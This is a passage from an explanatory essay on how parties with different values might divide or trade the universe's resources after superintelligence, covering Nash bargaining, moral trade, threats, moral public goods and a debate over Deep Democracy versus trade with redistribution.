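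Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe get 50, 30 and 20 percent of the resources, the same shares in which they divided the cost. Suppose also that a plan that gets half of the resources is worth half as much to everyone. Ana uses her half for plan P, while Ben and Chloe use theirs for plan R. The result is worth 5.5 to Ana, 5.5 to Ben and 4 to Chloe, the same as the expected value to each of a coin toss between P and R. Division helps more when some parties need only a small share to get most of what they want.

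### A certain share or a chance of everything

Eva and Felix are racing to build a superintelligence, and each has an even chance of winning control of all resources. Eva wants to settle as many galaxies as possible, so a fraction *x* of the resources is worth *x* to her. Felix wants a good home for his community and values the same fraction at *x*/(*x* + 0.001). A thousandth of the resources gives him about half the value of owning everything, and each further addition is worth less to him.

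| | Value to Eva | Value to Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Even gamble for everything | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99 percent for Eva, 1 percent for Felix | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 97 percent for Eva, 3 percent for Felix | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Half each | 0.50 | 0.998 |

Both would much rather have the 99 to 1 split than the gamble. If the gamble is the fallback, the Nash solution is close to the 97 to 3 split.

Felix accepts so little only because he might otherwise lose everything. If he securely owned half the resources, he would refuse to trade them for 1 percent. Eva would have to offer him something else he wanted, and in this example he wants nothing else. The large gain therefore comes from avoiding a winner-takes-all contest, and the parties have to agree before they know who has won.

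In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) compares such deals to insurance. A woman who wants one immortal copy of herself needs very few resources, but she would almost certainly lose a race for the whole universe. She can trade her tiny chance of owning everything for a near certainty of getting what she needs.

Tomasik's main example is a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from a fight. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least, while keeping some of every species.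 Tomasik supposes this compromise would be worth about 60 to each side.

The terms of a compromise depend on each side's power. If the ecologists had an 80 percent chance of winning, they would expect 80 from a fight and the welfarists 20. With one plausible set of compromises, the Nash solution would give the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Tomasik accepts that such bargains mean "might makes right", whatever people think of the stronger side's values. He also says that a movement that expects to grow should avoid settling too early, just as the founders of a promising company might refuse to sell it.

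Some parties would rather gamble on getting everything than split resources. If someone thinks that a happy brain twice as large is four times as valuable, half of the universe's matter is worth only a quarter as much to them as all of it, so they would prefer an even chance of everything to a guaranteed half. If two parties value resources in proportion to the amount and want incompatible things, a split is worth no more to them than a gamble in which each party's chance of getting everything equals its share. They gain from splitting only if a fight would waste resources or if they value different resources.

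Opponents also miss compromises that seem obviously worthwhile. Toby Ord suggested in 2008 that charities for and against gun control could each give up the same amount of campaigning and spend the money on a cause they both support. Tomasik knew of no organisation that arranged this. He suspects that each side overrates its own effectiveness and so rejects an equal exchange. Rival AI developers may have the same difficulty. If two developers each think they have a 70 percent chance of winning, no division of the resources can give both 70 percent.

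### Keeping to the division

Once the parties have spread into space, they may be unable to check whether the others are keeping their promises. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, is about 110 million light-years across. Even at light speed, the most distant delegates to a congress at its centre would need 55 million years to get there, and news of their decisions would take another 55 million to get back. The inhabitants of a galaxy could break the agreement, destroy the inspectors and deny having done so for a very long time.

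Tomasik therefore thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first spacecraft leave. The parties could take separate regions, or they could agree on one mixed cargo to send everywhere. The second method would put members of every faction in each region, where they could watch one another, and nobody would gain by racing to settle more than their share. Either plan requires AI systems that keep the same goals for billions of years, which Tomasik considers very hard.

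Borders also don't stop people from caring about what happens on the other side. Dan, who wanted to hurt Ana, Ben and Chloe, could no longer reach them if each lived safely on their own share, but he could create new people on his share and hurt those people instead. Tomasik compares such harms to pollution. If some factions ran programs that suffered, those who objected could offer them stars and planets in exchange for using painless programs. This works best when the harm is a by-product that the faction causing it would give up for little in return. Dan would demand a lot in return because he wants the harm itself.

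### Moral trade as a route to a very good future

A moral trade is an exchange in which parties with different values each give up what matters less to them for what matters more. For example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so he starts recycling and she stops littering. Both think the world is better as a result.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that partial moral agreement combined with trade between people with different goals is the most likely route to a "mostly-great" future, one that achieves most of the value possible. They assume that only a narrow range of futures is that good.

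Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will eventually accept the correct moral view and act on it. Objective moral truths, if they exist, may seem too alien for most people to care about. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones, even with superintelligent advisers. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if humanity reached a mostly-great future without anyone aiming at it. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore put more hope in a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, that accepts the correct view, devotes most of its resources to it and trades with everyone else.

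A minority can do well by dividing or trading resources if it wants things that others value less. A collector with a small share of the world's wealth could buy most of the surviving Roman coins showing Julius Caesar, because few of the current owners want them as much. Similarly, most people might want a pleasant society in the Milky Way, while a few utilitarians want to create as much well-being as possible anywhere. If the majority kept the Milky Way and the utilitarians took all the other reachable galaxies, each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

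Parties can also gain from trade if they prefer different materials or places, or if some are more patient or more tolerant of risk than others. Sometimes the same resources can serve two values. People who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom could together create a society whose members were both blissful and wise. Superintelligent delegates could search for such deals with little effort and might be able to write contracts that nobody could break. They would also give everyone better forecasts, so there might be fewer trades like Ana and Chloe's bet on fusion, which depend on disagreement about the facts.

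The trades work less well when everyone wants as much as possible of something very specific. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist, since neither would accept a temple to both gods. If the correct moral view also values resources in proportion to their amount, much depends on how large a share its supporters hold before trading starts. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that people with altruistic goals will be about ten times as common among those with such open-ended wants as in the whole population. If they were one in a thousand overall, they would still be only one in a hundred of the people competing for distant galaxies.

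Wealth alone may not make the others generous. Selfish wants can be open-ended too, as when someone wants ever more copies of themselves or more monuments than a rival has. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes but give away only about $50 billion, or 6 percent of that income. This suggests that it may be wise to bargain before people become rich, when they might still settle for a comfortable life instead of asking for galaxies.

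Two more conditions concern power. If only a few people hold it, the correct view may have no supporters among them. And if a majority makes all the decisions, it might ban something that matters enormously to a minority, even if most people in the majority hardly care. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not conclude that a mostly-great future is likely. MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. The essay's arguments raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent.

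### How threats could cancel the gains

Moorhouse and MacAskill worry most about threats. Moral concern gives bargainers new ways to threaten one another. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. He may then think the world would have been better without her, whether or not he gives in.

If people carry out even a few threats, they could undo the benefits of trade. Suppose 99 percent of resources go to good purposes and 1 percent to carrying out threats, but each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The good then adds up to 99 and the harm to 100, so the future is slightly worse than nothing. If harm and good count equally per unit, the same threats reduce the future's value by only about 2 percent.

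Moorhouse and MacAskill find that most of the major types of moral view are sensitive to such threats. The main exception is a view on which there is a limit to how good the future can be, harms don't weigh much more than benefits, and the two can offset each other. If nobody carried out threats, trade could lead to a mostly-great future on every type of view they consider except those on which the value of resources has no limit. They conclude that it is worth giving up a lot to prevent threats.

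Even threats that nobody carries out do harm, because people with good values may be less willing to make them and so lose resources to people who will. A legal system could forbid extortion, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure the parties would accept one or that it would last. They say they have not studied threats in depth and that little public research on them exists, partly because publishing it might teach people how to make threats.

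### Goods that everyone values a little

Trade has another weakness, even if nobody makes threats. Suppose 100 people each have one unit of resources. Each values a unit spent on their own project at 1 and a unit spent on a shared good, such as protecting nature, at 0.1, whoever contributes it. They don't care about one another's projects.

| | Value to a person who pays for the shared good | Value to a person who doesn't |
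|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | – | 1 |
| One person pays | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 99 people pay | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| Everyone pays | 10 | – |

Everyone is ten times better off if they all contribute than if nobody does. But whatever the others do, each person gains 0.9 by keeping their unit. Trading in pairs doesn't help, because two people who both agreed to contribute would get 0.2 each instead of the 1 they would have by keeping their units. Eleven people could agree to contribute and get 1.1 each, but each would prefer to be one of the 89 who benefit without contributing.

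Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) applies this reasoning to the distant future. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty or factory farming. Milton Friedman observed in 1962 that people might be willing to give to the poor only if they were sure that others did too.

Suppose a million people each own a galaxy and value their private projects a thousand times as much as a shared good. If each acts alone, each will spend everything on private projects. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million galaxies' worth of it, which is a thousand times better for each of them than the private projects. Two people, one who values bliss and one who values wisdom, can at most double what each gets by pursuing both with the same resources, because even a perfect combination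 only gives each of them the use of two galaxies instead of one.

A second example shows how the distribution of wealth matters. It assumes $100 trillion of wealth and people who value a dollar spent on a private project 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. They also need basic goods, which they value less the more they have.

| | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared good |
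|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | 0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | 0 |
| 10 billion equal owners who all pay together | $1 trillion | 0 | $99 trillion |

When 10 billion people pay together, each dollar one person gives brings 10 billion dollars to the shared good. Contributing is then twice as good a use of that person's money as a private project. Forethought concludes that how selfish people are may not matter much, as long as enough of them care a little about the same things and can make one another pay.

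These results depend on people's preferences. Many people today seem to give a fixed part of their income to charity and don't give more when they learn that a charity is very effective. If that continued, they would not spend more on the shared good when it became cheaper. With some other preferences, a dictator would fund more of the shared good than a coordinated population would, since one person's private wants are easier to satisfy than those of billions.

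People may also prefer to pool money in smaller groups. A nationalist who values their own nation's good 100 times as much as the world's would rather pool money with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people of all nations. And a group could agree on something harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

### Why a contract may not be enough

A contract under which people pay only if enough others sign may not solve the problem, even if superintelligent lawyers write it. If the contract requires everyone's signature, nobody can benefit without paying, but one stubborn or confused person can stop the whole project. If it requires only 90 percent of people to sign, each person may hold out, hoping that enough others will sign.

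Forethought models 1,000 people choosing independently whether to sign such a contract. Each signer would pay $1, and everyone values a dollar spent on the shared good at 1 cent. If 900 sign, each person gets $9 worth of benefit, whether or not they paid. In the equilibrium where everyone has the same nonzero probability of signing, that probability is about 89.5 percent, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. In a population of 100 million, the chance of success is 99 percent if people value the shared good at a thousandth of their private projects. It falls to 0.001 percent if they value it at a hundred-thousandth, even though success would still give each person $900 of benefit for $1.

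The calculation assumes that people can't coordinate their choices. If a contract named exactly 900 of the 1,000 people and needed all their signatures, each of them would have good reason to sign, because the project would fail otherwise. But everyone would rather be among the 100 left off the list, and a single refusal would again stop the project.

Advanced technology could create a new way to avoid paying. People who expected such a contract might use it to change their own preferences so that they no longer cared about the shared good, and the organisers would then leave them out. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. The organisers could announce in advance that they would include anyone who had ever cared, but people might change their preferences before the announcement.

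Forethought considers taxes, combined with widely spread power and a vote on what to fund, the best method so far. But taxes make people pay for things they don't value, and a minority's shared good may get nothing. The problem is easier for three partners because they can use a contract that all of them must sign, and if one refuses, the others can ask what that person wants. But three people can't multiply one another's contributions much, so Ana would gain from such a contract only if she valued the shared good at more than a third of her private project.

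People might also pay because of "evidential cooperation", in which someone treats their own decision to pay as evidence that similar beings elsewhere in the universe will too. Keeping their money would be evidence that the others were keeping theirs, so they would have no reason to free-ride. This could work even under a dictator, but only if the dictator accepted a disputed theory of rational choice and believed that enough similar beings existed.

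### Deep Democracy or trade with redistribution?

John proposes "Deep Democracy", an AI or a system of AIs that responds to everything each person values and how strongly they value it. He favours it partly as a hedge. Someone with unusual values may think the best use of resources is 10²⁰ times as good as the ordinary use. That person will probably get almost none of what they want if a majority decides everything, but if every view gets some influence, even a thousandth of the resources would be an enormous improvement. Developers would also have less reason to race, because the result would be the same whoever finished first.

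A reader asked how this would work if 1 percent of people wanted to reduce the suffering of wild animals, 49 percent wanted to spread nature and the rest didn't care. John suggested that people could rate the possible outcomes and the AI could look for a compromise where the product of the ratings is high, as in the Nash bargaining solution. The AI might spread a form of nature without animals that can suffer, or spread ordinary nature and look after the animals. He would prefer one bargain covering everything people value to a separate bargain on each issue.

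Moorhouse, who comments on the forum as finm, asked who would choose such a system. He argued that each person would most want an AI that pursues their own aims. Companies sell AI to millions of customers who want help with their own tasks, and few would buy a model that kept putting a general moral compromise first. He also thought that a system "responsive to every single person's values" sounded good almost by definition, but that any actual version would have to make hard trade-offs.

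Moorhouse thinks trade already does much of what John wants, without a central power to work out a compromise for everyone. People reveal how much they care by what they give up, and each can make thousands of separate bargains. States usually prefer a compromise to war, even without a world government. The main fault of trade is that rich people have more influence than poor people, which Moorhouse would address by redistributing wealth, perhaps on a large scale.

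John (tylermjohn) agreed that trade is a great way to reflect people's values in detail, especially if they start with similar wealth. He had no strong view on the method and sometimes thought that Deep Democracy meant free markets with a lot of redistribution. Moorhouse came to see the choice of method as the main question. He found the Nash solution appealing and agreed that simple majority rule could lead to a future far worse than the best one.

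The best argument for trade is that nobody has to build a machine that understands and fairly weighs every human value. If Ana misjudges what she wants, she wastes her own share, whereas a mistake in the rule a central AI follows could affect everyone. People can also keep changing their minds, and the designers don't have to decide in advance how to compare Ana's utility with Chloe's.

The best reply in defense of Deep Democracy is that trade depends on conditions it can't create. Somebody has to decide who owns what at the start, redistribute wealth, stop threats and collect taxes for shared goods. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that bargaining can be efficient without being fair, since those who start with more can use it to secure lasting advantages. It also points out that even a system that lets people leave any community they dislike needs an authority to protect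 that right, which nobody can opt out of. If two groups claim the same holy site, a lottery could settle the dispute, but someone would have to run it and enforce the result.

Under either system, animals and people not yet born depend on others to speak for them. John hopes that voters who care about animals would use their influence to give animals political standing. In a market, the same people would have to keep paying for the animals' protection.

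The two sides therefore disagree less about trade than about how much the parties should decide together. Dividing most resources and leaving a few matters to a common authority would combine the main advantages of both proposals. The authority would still need a rule for aggregating preferences, but only for those few matters. But an authority strong enough to stop the owner of a superintelligence from threatening others might also be strong enough to take everyone's share, so the parties would have to control it as carefully as a joint AI.
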